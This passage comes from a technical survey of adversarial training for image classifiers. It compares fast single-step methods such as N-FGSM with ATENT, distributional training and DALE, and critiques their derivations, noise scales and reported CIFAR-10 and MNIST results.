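| PGD-2 | 3 | 67.6 (88.5) | 49.6 (81.4) | 38.1 (72.9) | 9.6 (64.8) |
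| PGD-10 | 11 | 68.3 (88.3) | 51.3 (80.7) | 39.9 (71.2) | 32.2 (62.1) |

N-FGSM's noise doesn't improve robust accuracy at 4/255, where plain FGSM doesn't collapse. In this experiment, the noise helps only by preventing the collapse at larger radii. A random start within the cube only raises the radius at which FGSM first collapses, from 8/255 to 10/255. With a larger network, FGSM with a random start also collapsed at 8/255.

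N-FGSM is about as robust as GradAlign with a third of the compute, and slightly more robust at the two largest radii. It trails PGD-10 by 1.2 points at 4/255 and by 4.5 points at 16/255, but needs 2 passes per batch instead of 11. PGD-2 does better than N-FGSM up to 12/255, but some of its runs collapse at 16/255, so strong noise protects better than a second gradient step at that radius.

The default settings didn't work everywhere. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, the noise had to be three times the radius when the radius was 12/255. The larger network needed noise of four times the radius on CIFAR-10 at 16/255, and a smaller gradient step on SVHN at the two largest radii.

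In *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) reimplemented more than twenty methods and trained them with the same protocol and a perturbation limit of 8/255. They measured robust accuracy with AutoAttack, a standard combination of strong attacks. On CIFAR-10, N-FGSM scored 47.8% after 32 minutes of training, GradAlign 48.0% after 94 minutes, and PGD training 50.5% after 117 minutes. PGD training and the single-step methods all used weight averaging. Over three runs, FGSM with random start averaged 43.1% with a standard deviation of 5.3 points, compared with 0.4 points for N-FGSM.

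Plain FGSM scored 37.3% in that benchmark, even though Pan saw it collapse under the same protocol. The benchmark keeps the weights with the best PGD-10 accuracy on held-out images, and these can come from before the collapse, so a respectable score doesn't prove that training was stable.

### Why the noise might help

Andriushchenko and Flammarion argued that a random start helps because clipping then shortens the perturbation, which keeps the step in the region where the loss is nearly linear. This explanation fits FGSM with random start, whose perturbations are 11% shorter than FGSM's. But as de Jorge and colleagues pointed out, it can't explain N-FGSM, whose perturbations are 53% longer.

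At a radius of 8/255, training without noise collapsed even with large gradient steps, so noise doesn't help by making the perturbation longer. With noise of up to one radius, a step of 1.25ε gave a robust accuracy of 49.7%, but a step of 1.5ε reduced it to zero, so larger gradient steps need more noise.

De Jorge and colleagues favour the explanation that strong noise smooths the loss surface. Older theory links training on noisy inputs to a penalty on functions that change quickly, and in plots from the end of training, N-FGSM's loss surface looked about as regular as GradAlign's. But I would expect any network that hasn't collapsed to have a similarly regular surface, so the plots don't show that the noise prevents collapse by smoothing it.

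Teymourian and colleagues instead credit the variety of the perturbations, as Schwinn and colleagues did. If the end of the step keeps moving, the network can't lower its loss at one fixed distance and leave points closer to the original image unprotected. In an experiment that fits this account, de Jorge and colleagues multiplied each pixel's change in FGSM with random start by a random number between 0 and 1, which prevented the collapse at every radius they tried. But this also halves the average perturbation, so the experiment doesn't show whether the variety or the smaller size was responsible.

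A test in *SORA* gives the variety account little extra support. The method starts from random noise, estimates from the curvature of the loss how far to step, and then draws each pixel's step at random up to that limit. On PathMNIST, a set of small images of colorectal tissue, removing the random draw lowered PGD-10 accuracy only from 45.6% to 45.4%. Removing the curvature estimate lowered it to 17.2%, so with the random start in place, choosing a suitable step size mattered far more than varying it.

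*Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) presents a method that adds no noise and instead adapts the norm that defines the FGSM step. It prevented the collapse in all the configurations tested at 8/255, and in a separate benchmark its training took 1.02 times as much computation as FGSM. However, its AutoAttack accuracy of 49.6% on CIFAR-10 came from a version with a noisy start and an additional loss term.

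### Whether noise is enough

On CIFAR-10, strong noise has remained effective at large radii. Teymourian and colleagues retrained N-FGSM at a radius of 16/255, and it reached 29.2% PGD-10 accuracy without collapsing. Their own method scored 27.1% but had higher clean accuracy (67.7% against 61.2%).

Whether N-FGSM fails can depend more on the dataset than on the radius. On PathMNIST, it failed at 8/255, with 18.8% accuracy against PGD-10 and 1.9% against AutoAttack, compared with 35.5% for SORA. Raising the noise from two to three times the radius barely helped. Halving the gradient step raised PGD-10 accuracy to 37.1%, but lowered it from 48.7% to 39.8% on CIFAR-10.

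Schwinn and colleagues had already tested networks trained with their noisy single step at 4/255 on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small clothing images. The networks had 64% accuracy against 50-step PGD but 3% against an attack that uses only loss values. Training had made the gradients misleading, so even a long PGD attack overstated the robustness. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was roughly the same against both attacks.

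Their remedy was to add more noise, using a first layer that redraws each pixel value from a Gaussian with a learned variance. With this layer, accuracy on Fashion-MNIST was at least 67% against both attacks. On CIFAR-10, the lower of the two accuracies under attack rose from 50% to 57%, while clean accuracy fell from 77% to 66%. The layer stays active at test time, which makes attacks harder to compute. The attacks averaged over many noise draws to compensate, but the gain still combines the effect of training with the effect of randomness at test time.

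A noisy start also wasn't enough to prevent collapse in Pan. The method there begins with noise of half the radius and adds loss terms that tie the outputs for clean and perturbed images together, yet half of its CIFAR-10 runs at 8/255 collapsed. Resetting the weights to their running average whenever validation accuracy dropped by more than eight points kept all four runs robust, with an average AutoAttack accuracy of 50.5%. Pan notes that four runs without a collapse are still compatible with a true collapse rate as high as 53%.

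### How this differs from Langevin noise

N-FGSM differs from a Langevin chain mainly in the size and number of its noise draws. The order of noise and gradient is a smaller difference, because each gradient after the first in a Langevin chain is also taken at a point that noise has already moved. N-FGSM draws its noise once, with a standard deviation of 1.15 times the radius, or about 0.036 at a radius of 8/255. That is roughly 360 times the noise coefficient that Robey and colleagues used for each Langevin step on CIFAR-10. N-FGSM then takes a single gradient step, so no later steps can use the loss to reshape the distribution of perturbations.

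N-FGSM also has no temperature. Multiplying the loss by ten doesn't change the sign of any gradient, so N-FGSM would still draw its perturbations from the same distribution, whereas the Gibbs distribution would change as if the temperature had been divided by ten. On a linear loss, N-FGSM's change to each pixel is uniformly distributed from −ε to 3ε, where positive changes raise the loss. The Gibbs density rises exponentially up to ε and is zero beyond it.

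Noise improves single-step training by preventing a collapse that did not occur with PGD-10 at any radius in the comparison above. A Langevin inner loop usually takes about as many steps as PGD-10, so these gains may not carry over to Langevin training.

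## ATENT: averaging the loss over high-loss neighbours

ATENT, short for Adversarial Training with ENTropy, adds noise at every step of a multi-step inner loop. PGD training minimises the loss at one perturbed input per image. Jagatap and colleagues designed ATENT to minimise the average loss over a whole distribution of them, which favours perturbations that have high loss and lie close to the image. Their basic version measures closeness by the ℓ2 norm, the ordinary length ‖δ‖ of the perturbation, and has the density

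p(δ) ∝ exp( L(δ) − (γ/2)‖δ‖² ).

This is a Gibbs density at temperature T = 1, with a penalty on distance in place of the cube's boundary. The constant γ sets how steeply the penalty rises. Jagatap and colleagues also assign zero probability to any input whose loss exceeds a cap, so that the density has a finite integral, but the updates don't use the cap.

### The debt to Entropy-SGD

The idea comes from Entropy-SGD, a method that Chaudhari and colleagues developed to help ordinary networks generalise. It looks for weights in wide valleys of the loss by minimising

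−log ∫ exp( −L(θ′) − (γ/2)‖θ − θ′‖² ) dθ′,

which is low when many weights θ′ near θ have low loss. The inner loop is a Langevin chain over weights, and the outer step moves θ towards the chain's running average. ATENT applies the same construction to inputs. It also flips the sign of the loss, since an adversary looks for high loss.

Wide valleys in weight space give almost no protection against perturbed inputs. When Jagatap and colleagues used PGD-20 at a radius of 0.3 to attack MNIST networks, the one trained with Entropy-SGD had a robust accuracy of 1.17%, compared with 0.97% for ordinary training.

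### The algorithm for ℓ2 perturbations

For each batch of images, the ℓ2 version works as follows.

1. Add a random, normally distributed perturbation to each image.
2. Update the perturbation with δ ← δ + η(∇L(δ) − γδ) + σ√(2η) ξ, where ξ is fresh standard Gaussian noise and σ scales it. The term −γδ pulls the perturbed input back towards the image.
3. Compute the loss at the new perturbed input and fold it into a running average, μ ← (1 − α)μ + αL(δ).
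4. Repeat the previous two steps K times.
5. Hold the perturbed inputs fixed and take a gradient step on the weights to lower μ.

The running average is meant to estimate the average loss over the distribution, but α is 0.9 in the MNIST experiments. If α weights the newest loss, as it does in the Entropy-SGD listing that Jagatap and colleagues print, the last perturbed input carries 90% of the weight and the one before it 9%, so training is close to PGD, which uses only the final point. The first version of the paper, from August 2020, instead divides the running total by the number of steps at every update. With 20 steps, this gives the last input 95% of the weight and shrinks the whole loss to about a nineteenth, which has much the same effect as a smaller learning rate.

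The noise scale creates a larger gap between the method and its stated density. A Langevin update samples at temperature T = σ², so sampling from that density requires σ = 1. Jagatap and colleagues set σ to 0.001, which gives T = 10⁻⁶.

The MNIST experiments used γ = 0.05, 40 steps of size 0.25 and a test radius of 2. Where the loss is flat, the stated density with this γ is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 4.5 per pixel, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. A typical sample would lie about 125 from the image, which is more than sixty times the radius and far outside the "immediate neighborhood" that the paper describes. With σ = 0.001, the noise moves the image by only about 0.1 over the 40 steps. This small noise keeps the perturbed inputs close to the original image, but it also makes the chain almost plain gradient ascent with a pull towards that image.

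The pull is also weak. Each step shrinks the perturbation by 1.25%, so without a gradient pushing it outwards, a perturbation would lose about 40% of its length over 40 steps. No projection limits the length to 2, so images with steep gradients can receive longer perturbations than PGD training with that radius would allow.

### The term missing from the gradient

ATENT's stated objective is the average of L over p. Like the average loss over Gibbs samples in the cube, it has a covariance term in its gradient, because p depends on the weights. Differentiating p with respect to the weights gives p · (∇L − E[∇L]), where E averages over p, and the product rule then gives

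∇E[L] = E[∇L] + Cov(L, ∇L).

The covariance is positive along directions in weight space that raise the loss most where it is already high. ATENT's outer step estimates only the first term of the gradient and omits the covariance. With exact samples, it would therefore descend a Gaussian-weighted soft maximum of the loss rather than the average loss that Jagatap and colleagues state as the objective. Entropy-SGD does not have this mismatch because its objective is the logarithm of an integral, whose gradient has no covariance term.

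For a linear loss, omitting the covariance term halves the penalty on steep gradients. If the loss has gradient g with respect to the input, p is a Gaussian centred at δ = g/γ, and the average loss exceeds the clean loss by ‖g‖²/γ. Without the covariance term, the update descends the clean loss plus only ‖g‖²/(2γ). Halving γ would restore the full penalty. Researchers tune γ in practice anyway, so the error affects the description of the method more than its training.

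In the same example, changing the temperature makes the Gaussian wider or narrower but leaves its centre at g/γ, so both expressions stay the same. In the cube, however, noise lowers the average loss because the walls stop the noise from spreading equally in both directions. With a quadratic penalty, noise can affect the average loss only where the loss is curved.

### From ℓ2 to ℓ∞

The cube used in most CIFAR-10 work limits the ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single pixel value. Jagatap and colleagues first adapted their method by replacing the squared length in the density with this norm. The norm's gradient is zero for every pixel value except the one with the largest change. At each step, the loss gradient can push all 3,072 pixel values of a CIFAR-10 image outwards while the penalty pulls back only one, so it would take 3,072 steps to pull back each value once.

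In the journal version (2022), Jagatap and colleagues report that the algorithm failed to converge with this rule because many pixels typically had large changes at the same time. The first version had nevertheless presented results with the rule, including a robust accuracy of 41.8% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. This was possible because the penalty weight γ was only 10⁻⁵, or 10⁻⁷ for one network, so 20 steps of the rule could pull the pixels back by no more than 0.0002 in total, compared with a radius of 0.031. The penalty therefore had almost no effect, and the 41.8% is not evidence that the rule works.

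The final ℓ∞ version drops the penalty. It takes gradient steps with noise and no constraint, then clips each pixel's change to between −1/γ and 1/γ at the last step. Here γ no longer weights a term in a density; it is just the reciprocal of the radius. Jagatap and colleagues also tried clipping after every step, as PGD does, and found that a single clip at the end gave better results. (Their formula, taken literally, clips only the movement made in the last step. That would let the total change grow far beyond the radius, so they presumably mean the total.)

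Without a penalty or a boundary during the run, the chain has no target density to converge to. The loss gradient can move it further from the image at every step, and only the number of steps limits how far it goes.

### How much noise ATENT adds on CIFAR-10

For CIFAR-10, Jagatap and colleagues give a noise scale of 0.001, a step size of 0.007 and ten steps. The noise in one step has a standard deviation of

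0.001 × √(2 × 0.007) = 0.00012

per pixel value. Ten independent draws add up to 0.00037, which is 1.2% of the radius and about a tenth of one brightness step. The noise in N-FGSM, which prevents catastrophic overfitting, is roughly a hundred times larger. If 0.001 were the standard deviation of the whole noise term, and not a factor in it, the total would still be only 10% of the radius.

At the stated temperature of 1, the noise in each step would be 0.12 per pixel value, nearly four times the radius. In the linear example where FGSM raises the loss by 5, an ideal sampler in the cube raises it by 0.003 at T = 1 and by 4.997 at T = 0.000001. The density in the paper therefore describes nearly random noise, while the experiments come close to maximising the loss.

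It is unclear whether this experiment used the raw gradient, as the article's formulas do, and whether it averaged the gradient over the batch, as the listing in the first version does. With a typical raw gradient of 0.0001 per pixel, ten steps of 0.007 would move a pixel by 0.000007, or 0.02% of the radius, and averaging over a batch of 128 would make the movement even smaller. The network would be training on little more than its random starting noise, which gives almost no protection against gradient attacks. ATENT's robust accuracy of 57% is therefore strong evidence that the experiments used the sign of the gradient. Jagatap and colleagues also took their MNIST step size from TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that uses signed steps. If they used the sign, averaging over the batch would make no difference, because dividing a gradient by 128 doesn't change its sign.

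The radius for CIFAR-10 is also doubtful. The article gives γ = 1/0.0031, which is almost certainly a misprint for 1/0.031. The printed value would clip every change to 0.0031, or 0.8/255, and a network trained at that radius would be very unlikely to keep 57% accuracy at ten times the radius. On MNIST, γ = 3.33 gives 1/γ = 0.3, which matches the radius of the attack.

If both corrections are right, the final clip removes most of the little noise there is. Ten signed steps of 0.007 add up to 0.07, more than the full width of the cube. If a pixel starts inside the cube and its gradient keeps the same sign throughout, it therefore ends outside, and the clip moves it to the boundary regardless of the noise. Noise can remain only in pixels whose gradient changes sign. In this respect, ATENT on CIFAR-10 is PGD with a late projection, and most of its randomness comes from the starting point, as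 in PGD.

### Results on CIFAR-10 and MNIST

Jagatap and colleagues used ATENT to train a wide residual network with 34 layers and about 48 million weights for 76 passes through CIFAR-10. They compared ATENT with PGD training, TRADES and MART. TRADES penalises differences between the predictions for clean and perturbed images, and MART gives extra weight to images that the model already misclassifies. The table shows accuracy in percent. The PGD-20, Carlini–Wagner and DeepFool attacks use a radius of 8/255. DeepFool looks for the smallest change that flips the label.

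| Test | PGD training | TRADES | MART | ATENT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 87.30 | 84.92 | 84.17 | 85.67 |
| PGD-20 | 47.04 (56.80 with early stopping) | 56.61 | 57.39 | 57.23 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 49.27 | 62.67 | 54.53 | 62.34 |
| DeepFool | not given | 58.15 | 55.89 | 57.21 |

Under PGD-20, ATENT leads PGD training by 10.2 points, but by only 0.4 points when PGD training stops early, before its robust accuracy on test data declines. The second comparison is the fair one because ATENT also stopped early. The CIFAR-10 test set has 10,000 images, so each accuracy has a sampling error of about half a point. ATENT's 0.4-point lead could easily be chance, and so could MART's 0.16-point lead over ATENT.

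The way Jagatap and colleagues chose the stopping point may also have favoured ATENT. For CIFAR-10, they searched over stopping points and reported the best robust accuracy they found, which would inflate the score if they searched on the test images. For MNIST, they chose the stopping point using a separate validation set.

The Carlini–Wagner results are harder to interpret. TRADES is six percentage points more accurate under this attack than under PGD-20, but MART is three points less accurate. Jagatap and colleagues used published figures for the other methods where they could, so the results may come from different implementations of the attack. If so, ATENT's eight-point lead over MART under Carlini–Wagner is as likely to reflect differences in the attack as differences in training.

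None of these scores is high by current standards. The top entry on RobustBench, a public leaderboard, reaches 73.71% robust accuracy at 8/255 under AutoAttack, using a much larger network and 300 million extra synthetic images.

On MNIST, the methods had nearly the same accuracy under an ℓ∞ PGD-20 attack with a radius of 0.3: 96.44% for ATENT, 96.01% for PGD training, 96.07% for TRADES and 96.48% for MART. Under the Carlini–Wagner attack at the same radius, the gaps were wider, with ATENT at 97.40%, MART at 96.10% and PGD training at 94.25%. ATENT also led PGD training in the ℓ2 tests. Under a 40-step PGD attack with a radius of 2, ATENT scored 77.21% and PGD training 72.94%, with almost the same clean accuracy (98.66% and 98.76%). TRADES scored 76.08%, but its clean accuracy was lower, at 97.54%. The ℓ2 version of ATENT can train on perturbations longer than 2, which could explain some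 or all of its lead.

Jagatap and colleagues also tested ℓ2-ATENT with randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes the most common answer. The size of the majority determines a radius within which, with high statistical confidence, no perturbation can change the answer. For a 20-layer network on CIFAR-10, they describe these guarantees as competitive with those of a smoothed TRADES model. The smoothing noise is added at test time and is separate from the Langevin noise, so this result is little evidence of what the Langevin noise contributes.

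Adding the noise costs almost nothing. In the first version's timings on CIFAR-10, the ℓ∞ method took 16,745 seconds to train and PGD 16,985.

Jagatap and colleagues note that ATENT has the best or second-best robust accuracy against every attack in their tables, and take this as a sign that it generalises better across attacks than other defences. Training on more varied perturbed inputs could have that effect, but noise of about 1% of the radius adds hardly any variety.

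A run of ATENT with σ = 0 would show what the noise contributes. The comparison with PGD training can't isolate that effect, because the two methods also differ in when they project and how they average the loss.

### Learning the distribution directly

A sampler isn't the only way to train on a distribution of perturbations. In 2020, Dong, Deng and colleagues, in *Adversarial Distributional Training for Robust Deep Learning*, proposed to give the distribution adjustable parameters and fit them by gradient ascent. For each image, the inner step looks for the distribution p that maximises

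J(p) = E[L(δ)] + λH(p),

where the average E is over perturbations drawn from p, H is the entropy of p, a measure of how spread out it is, and λ is a constant. Without the entropy term, the best distribution would put all its probability on the worst perturbation, and the method would reduce to ordinary adversarial training.

As in the adversary's problem behind the soft maximum, the best of all distributions on the cube would be the Gibbs distribution, here with T = λ. Dong and colleagues restrict p to a family that they can sample from without a chain. In the simplest version, each pixel's perturbation is

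δᵢ = ε · tanh(μᵢ + σᵢrᵢ),

where rᵢ is a standard Gaussian draw. The tanh function lies between −1 and 1, so the perturbation always stays inside the cube and needs no clipping. Gradient ascent adjusts μᵢ and σᵢ for every pixel of every image. Because each draw is a smooth function of these parameters, the loss gradient passes straight through the draw to them. The noise therefore has a size that the loss and the entropy term set together, whereas ATENT fixes its noise in advance.

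The entropy term also lets ATENT omit the covariance. Dong and colleagues prove that, if a unique distribution maximises J, the gradient of that maximum with respect to the weights equals the gradient of J with the distribution held fixed. A small shift away from this distribution changes J only to second order, so the outer step can ignore it. The theorem assumes that J is continuously differentiable in the weights and that the densities in the family are bounded and equicontinuous. It also requires the true maximiser, which gradient ascent may not find.

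Choosing each pixel's perturbation independently does little harm when the loss is linear, because the Gibbs density then also treats the pixels independently. But if the loss has separate peaks at two distant corners of the cube, a distribution with independent pixels can't cover both without also covering many mixtures of them, where the loss may be low.

Each inner step averages the gradient over k random draws, so this version takes about k times as long as PGD training. To save time, Dong and colleagues also trained a generator, a second network that takes an image and outputs μ and σ. In a third version, the generator takes random numbers along with the image and outputs a perturbation directly. This allows distributions of almost any shape, but the entropy no longer has a formula, so they maximise a lower bound on it.

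On 100 test images, perturbations from the learned distributions were on average 1.95 apart in ℓ2 distance, compared with 1.56 for PGD with random restarts. For scale, two random corners of the cube of radius 8/255 are about 2.46 apart. The learned perturbations were more varied than PGD's and about as strong an attack.

Dong and colleagues argue that training on this variety flattens the loss around each image, and they report better overall robustness than PGD training. Their curvature measurements support the argument only weakly. The largest curvature of the loss averaged 0.024 for PGD training and between 0.018 and 0.021 for the three versions of their method. The standard deviations across images were larger than these averages. Ordinary training gave 1.83, so PGD training already achieved nearly all the flattening.

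### Perturbations that repel each other

Another approach, used in *Adversarial Training via Adaptive Knowledge Amalgamation of an Ensemble of Teachers* (Hamidi and Ye, 2024), updates several perturbed copies of an image together with Stein variational gradient descent, a method from Bayesian statistics. The copies, called particles, start at random points around the image. Each particle then moves by a weighted sum of the loss gradients at all the particles, with nearer particles counting for more, plus a repulsion term that pushes it away from its neighbours. After each step, the method projects every particle back into the cube.

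The method adds no noise after the random start. Repulsion between particles replaces the noise of a Langevin chain, and its weight corresponds to the temperature. A function called a kernel determines which particles count as near. If the kernel is very narrow, the particles don't affect one another and the method becomes PGD with random restarts. If it is very wide, the repulsion vanishes and all the particles follow the same combined gradient.

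Hamidi and Ye compared ten particles with ten runs of PGD on one CIFAR-10 image, using 20 steps at a radius of 8/255.

| | PGD restarts | Stein particles |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance between perturbed inputs | 17.1 | 78.4 |
| Average loss | 41.2 | 37.8 |
| Standard deviation of loss | 3.4 | 7.5 |
| Highest loss | 43.2 | 43.7 |

The particles were 4.6 times as far apart, had an 8% lower average loss, and included one perturbed input with a slightly higher loss than any that PGD found. The unit of distance is unclear. Hamidi and Ye call it the ℓ∞ distance, but two perturbations within this radius can't differ by more than 16 brightness steps in any pixel, so both reported distances are too large to be ℓ∞ distances. The test also covers only one image.

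Their training method combines the particles with several other changes. Each particle goes to a different large teacher network, and the teachers train simultaneously on their own perturbed inputs. A smaller student network receives the clean image and learns both the correct label and the teachers' combined outputs. If the student is more robust, the cause could be the varied perturbations, the use of several teachers, or learning from larger networks. Giving every teacher an independent PGD restart, with everything else unchanged, would isolate the effect of the repulsion.

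## DALE: Langevin sampling with a limit on clean loss

ATENT starts from a distribution of perturbations that its designers chose. DALE, short for Dual Adversarial Learning, starts from the usual min-max problem, and Robey and colleagues derive a distribution from it. DALE also limits the average loss on unaltered images, so that training for robustness can't sacrifice too much clean accuracy. The full problem is

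min over θ of E[ max over allowed δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ], subject to E[ L(θ, x, y) ] ≤ ρ,

where the user sets ρ. The sampler comes from rewriting the maximum, and the limit on clean loss adds a second term to the outer step.

### From a worst perturbation to a distribution

For one image and fixed weights, the maximum loss over the cube is the smallest number t for which L(δ) ≤ t at every allowed δ. Finding it means minimising one number subject to infinitely many constraints, one for each allowed perturbation. Mathematicians call this a semi-infinite problem.

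The standard way to handle constraints is to give each one a Lagrange multiplier, here a weight λ(δ) ≥ 0 that charges for violating it. Adding the charges to t gives

t + ∫ λ(δ)(L(δ) − t) dδ = t(1 − ∫ λ(δ) dδ) + ∫ λ(δ)L(δ) dδ.

Since t is free, minimising over it drives the expression to minus infinity unless the multipliers integrate to 1. The best multipliers therefore form a probability density. The first term then vanishes, leaving the average loss over perturbations drawn from λ. The original problem is linear in t, so no gap opens between the two versions:

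max over δ of L(δ) = max over densities λ of ∫ λ(δ)L(δ) dδ.

The right-hand side is linear in λ however many local maxima the loss has, but the search is now over functions on a 3,072-dimensional cube instead of points in it.

### What the equivalence proves about worst-case inputs

Robey and colleagues emphasise that the optimal distribution is non-atomic, meaning that it gives each individual perturbation zero probability. Any distribution with a density is non-atomic. An atomic distribution puts positive probability on at least one point, as PGD training does when it settles on one perturbed input. They conclude that training can solve the min-max problem without finding worst-case perturbations, and note that their result doesn't show that the new problem finds them.

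That conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because an optimal density may not exist. In the linear example, the loss reaches its maximum gain of 5 at only one corner. Every density gives some weight to other points, so its average gain is below 5, although densities concentrated near the corner can come arbitrarily close. The maximum on the right-hand side is therefore really a supremum, and no density attains it. An optimal density exists only if the loss equals its maximum throughout a region with positive volume.

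A nearly optimal density must also put most of its probability on nearly worst inputs. If the maximum gain is 5 and the density's average gain is 4.9, at most a tenth of its samples can have a gain below 4. The equivalence restates the problem, but solving it still requires finding the small part of the cube where the loss is high.

### The closed form and the cap behind it

Robey and colleagues next give a formula for the optimal density:

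λ(δ) = [ (L(δ) − μ)/γ ]₊,

where [z]₊ is z if z is positive and zero otherwise. Perturbations with a loss below μ have no probability, and above μ the density rises in proportion to the excess. The constant γ > 0 controls how spread out the density is, and μ takes whatever value makes the total probability 1.

The proof adds a condition, ∫ λ(δ)² dδ ≤ c, which stops the density from becoming too concentrated. With multipliers γ for this condition and μ for the total probability, the best λ at each point maximises λL − γλ² − μλ. Setting the derivative to zero gives λ = (L − μ)/(2γ), and renaming 2γ as γ gives the formula.

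Robey and colleagues justify the cap by arguing that the optimal density must have a finite squared integral, so some value of c allows it. But where no optimal density exists, every finite cap lowers the adversary's best average loss, and the formula is then exact for a weaker adversary than the one in the min-max problem. The cap limits the chi-squared divergence from uniform noise, much as the soft maximum penalises the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Both divergences measure how much two distributions differ. Here γ acts like a temperature. As it falls to zero, μ rises to the maximum loss and the density concentrates on the perturbations with the highest loss.

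Volume determines where the samples fall, as it does for the Gibbs distribution. In the linear CIFAR-10 example with μ set at a gain of 4, the density is highest at the corner, but the region just above μ is so much larger that a typical sample has a gain of about 4.0007. The choice of μ therefore effectively sets the loss of the perturbed inputs.

### A density proportional to the loss

DALE sets μ to zero in this density, which makes it proportional to the loss itself. Robey and colleagues call the result an over-smoothed version of the optimal density. DALE doesn't use the optimal density because nobody knows μ and γ in advance. That density is also zero wherever the loss is below μ, so a gradient sampler starting there would get no direction.

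In high dimension, the simplification removes nearly all the adversary's strength. When perturbations are sampled with density proportional to the loss, their average loss exceeds that of uniform noise by the variance of the loss divided by its mean. In the linear example with a mean loss of 1, this gain is 0.0027 out of a possible 5, so exact samples are practically random noise, like Gibbs samples at T = 1.

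Since L = exp(log L), this density is also a Gibbs density with log L in place of L and a temperature of 1. The gradient of log L is ∇L/L, which points in the same direction as ∇L. At another temperature T, a Langevin sampler on log L targets a density proportional to L^(1/T), which puts more weight on high loss as T falls.

### Three printed versions of the update

Robey and colleagues print the inner update in three forms. In each, the projection Π onto the cube follows.

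| Where it appears | Update before projection | Noise ξ |
|---|---|---|
| Equation 10, and Algorithm 1 in the conference version | δ + η · sign( ∇ log L + √(2ηT) ξ ) | Laplace |
| Algorithm 1 in the preprint | δ + η∇ log L + √(2ηT) ξ | Laplace |
| Appendix A | δ + ∇ log L + √(2ηT) ξ | Gaussian |

Laplace noise has a sharper peak and heavier tails than Gaussian noise, and the version here has a variance of 2. This variance doubles the effective temperature in the preprint's Algorithm 1 when the steps are small. The Gaussian formula in Appendix A is missing a step size in front of the gradient, presumably by mistake, since the derivation in Appendix E has one.

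That derivation uses Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a sampling method that gives each pixel a random momentum and lets the pixel move like a particle. If kinetic energy grows with the square of the momentum, the result is the usual Langevin update with a raw gradient. If kinetic energy grows with the absolute value of the momentum, each pixel moves at constant speed and only the sign of its momentum matters, which leads to equation 10.

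A sign update with noise inside the sign can be a valid sampler, but only with far more noise than DALE uses. One short step of the Hamiltonian method adds (η/2)∇ log L to a fresh momentum ξ, then moves the pixel by η in the direction of the sum. In the form of equation 10, the noise has a coefficient of 2/η, which is 255 for steps of 2/255. Robey and colleagues set this coefficient to 0.0001 on CIFAR-10.

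The paper also presents FGSM and PGD as limits of DALE as T falls to zero. This is exact for equation 10 with cross-entropy loss, because removing the noise leaves sign(∇ log L), which equals sign(∇L). One step of size ε from the clean image is then FGSM, and several smaller steps are PGD without its random start. With the raw-gradient update, the limit is ordinary gradient ascent, not signed PGD. The claim applies to the update rule, not the distribution, which concentrates on the global maximum as T falls.

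### How much noise DALE adds on CIFAR-10

The experiments most likely used equation 10. With a raw gradient and a step of 2/255, a pixel in the linear example would move by about 0.0004 per step, or 1.3% of the radius, so ten steps would produce weak perturbations. A raw-gradient run would have needed a much larger step size, and the paper's appendix gives no step size for the Langevin update. Robey and colleagues also describe each iteration as effectively a PGD step with noise.

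It is safe to infer that the main CIFAR-10 runs used ten steps, because the ten-step entry in a comparison of step counts has exactly the same three accuracies as the run with ρ = 1.0 in the main sweep over limits. If the step size was 2/255, as for the PGD baseline, a noise coefficient of 0.0001 corresponds to T = 0.0000006. At that temperature, the raw-gradient sampler would target a density proportional to the loss raised to a power of about 1.6 million, which is very different from the density that motivates it, proportional to the loss itself.

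Laplace noise with coefficient c inside the sign function reverses a pixel's direction with probability ½ exp(−|g|/c), where g is the gradient of the log loss with respect to that pixel. At c = 0.0001, this probability is 18% for a gradient of 0.0001 and about 1 in 44,000 for a gradient of 0.001, so the noise mostly reverses the direction of pixels that have the least effect on the loss.

This limits how much the noise can weaken a perturbation. Reversing one pixel costs 2η|g| in log loss, so the expected cost is η|g| exp(−|g|/c), which is largest at |g| = c. Summed over 3,072 pixels with η = 2/255, it is at most 0.0009 per step. If the loss is nearly linear over each step, ten steps of noise lower the final loss by less than 1%, whatever the gradients are. (If the code averages the loss over a batch of 128 images before differentiating, the gradients shrink and the bound rises to 11% per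 step.)

Robey and colleagues varied the noise alone in only one experiment, a search for a good noise coefficient. They tried values from 0.000001 to 0.1 in factors of ten and found that robust performance began to degrade above 0.0001, though 0.001 worked well on MNIST. They give no accuracies for this search and did not try zero, so we don't know whether 0.0001 was better than no noise.

### The limit on clean loss

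DALE enforces the limit with another multiplier, the dual variable ν. The outer step lowers the loss on perturbed images plus ν times the loss on clean images, and a separate update adjusts the weight:

ν ← max( 0, ν + η_d · (average clean loss − ρ) ).

The weight ν starts at zero, rises while the clean loss is above the limit, and falls once it is below. On CIFAR-10, the step size η_d was 0.001. Robey and colleagues plot a run in which the clean loss started above the limit and ν grew until, after several passes through the data, the network met the limit. The weight then decreased, giving the robust loss more influence on training.

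(Algorithm 1 updates ν once per pass. At that rate ν could grow to only about 0.3 in 200 passes when ρ = 0.8, even if the clean loss never fell below the 2.3 of random guessing. The code probably updates it after every batch.)

A theorem gives conditions under which the limit carries over to new data. With high probability, at least one minimiser of the training problem has a clean loss on the underlying distribution of at most ρ plus an error that shrinks as the training set grows. The value of the training problem is also close to that of the original problem. The theorem assumes that some network meets the limit with a margin, that the class of networks is rich enough to approximate mixtures of its members, and that both the clean and the robust loss on training data are close to their true averages for every choice of weights. The last assumption presupposes much of what one would want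 to know about a robust classifier. The theorem also uses the true maximum over perturbations, so it does not cover the sampler.

Robey and colleagues cite the guarantee for log-concave densities to support their sampler, and give the softmax output of a convolutional network as an example. Softmax turns a network's final scores into probabilities. Those probabilities are log-concave in the scores, but the scores are a complicated function of the pixels, so the probabilities generally aren't log-concave in the perturbation. DALE also targets a density proportional to the loss, not to a probability.

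### Why the CIFAR-10 runs resemble TRADES

On CIFAR-10, DALE used cross-entropy only for the clean loss. For both the inner search and the robust part of the outer step, it used the KL divergence, the loss that TRADES uses to compare predictions for clean and perturbed images. The outer step therefore minimises

KL(clean, perturbed) + ν · cross-entropy(clean).

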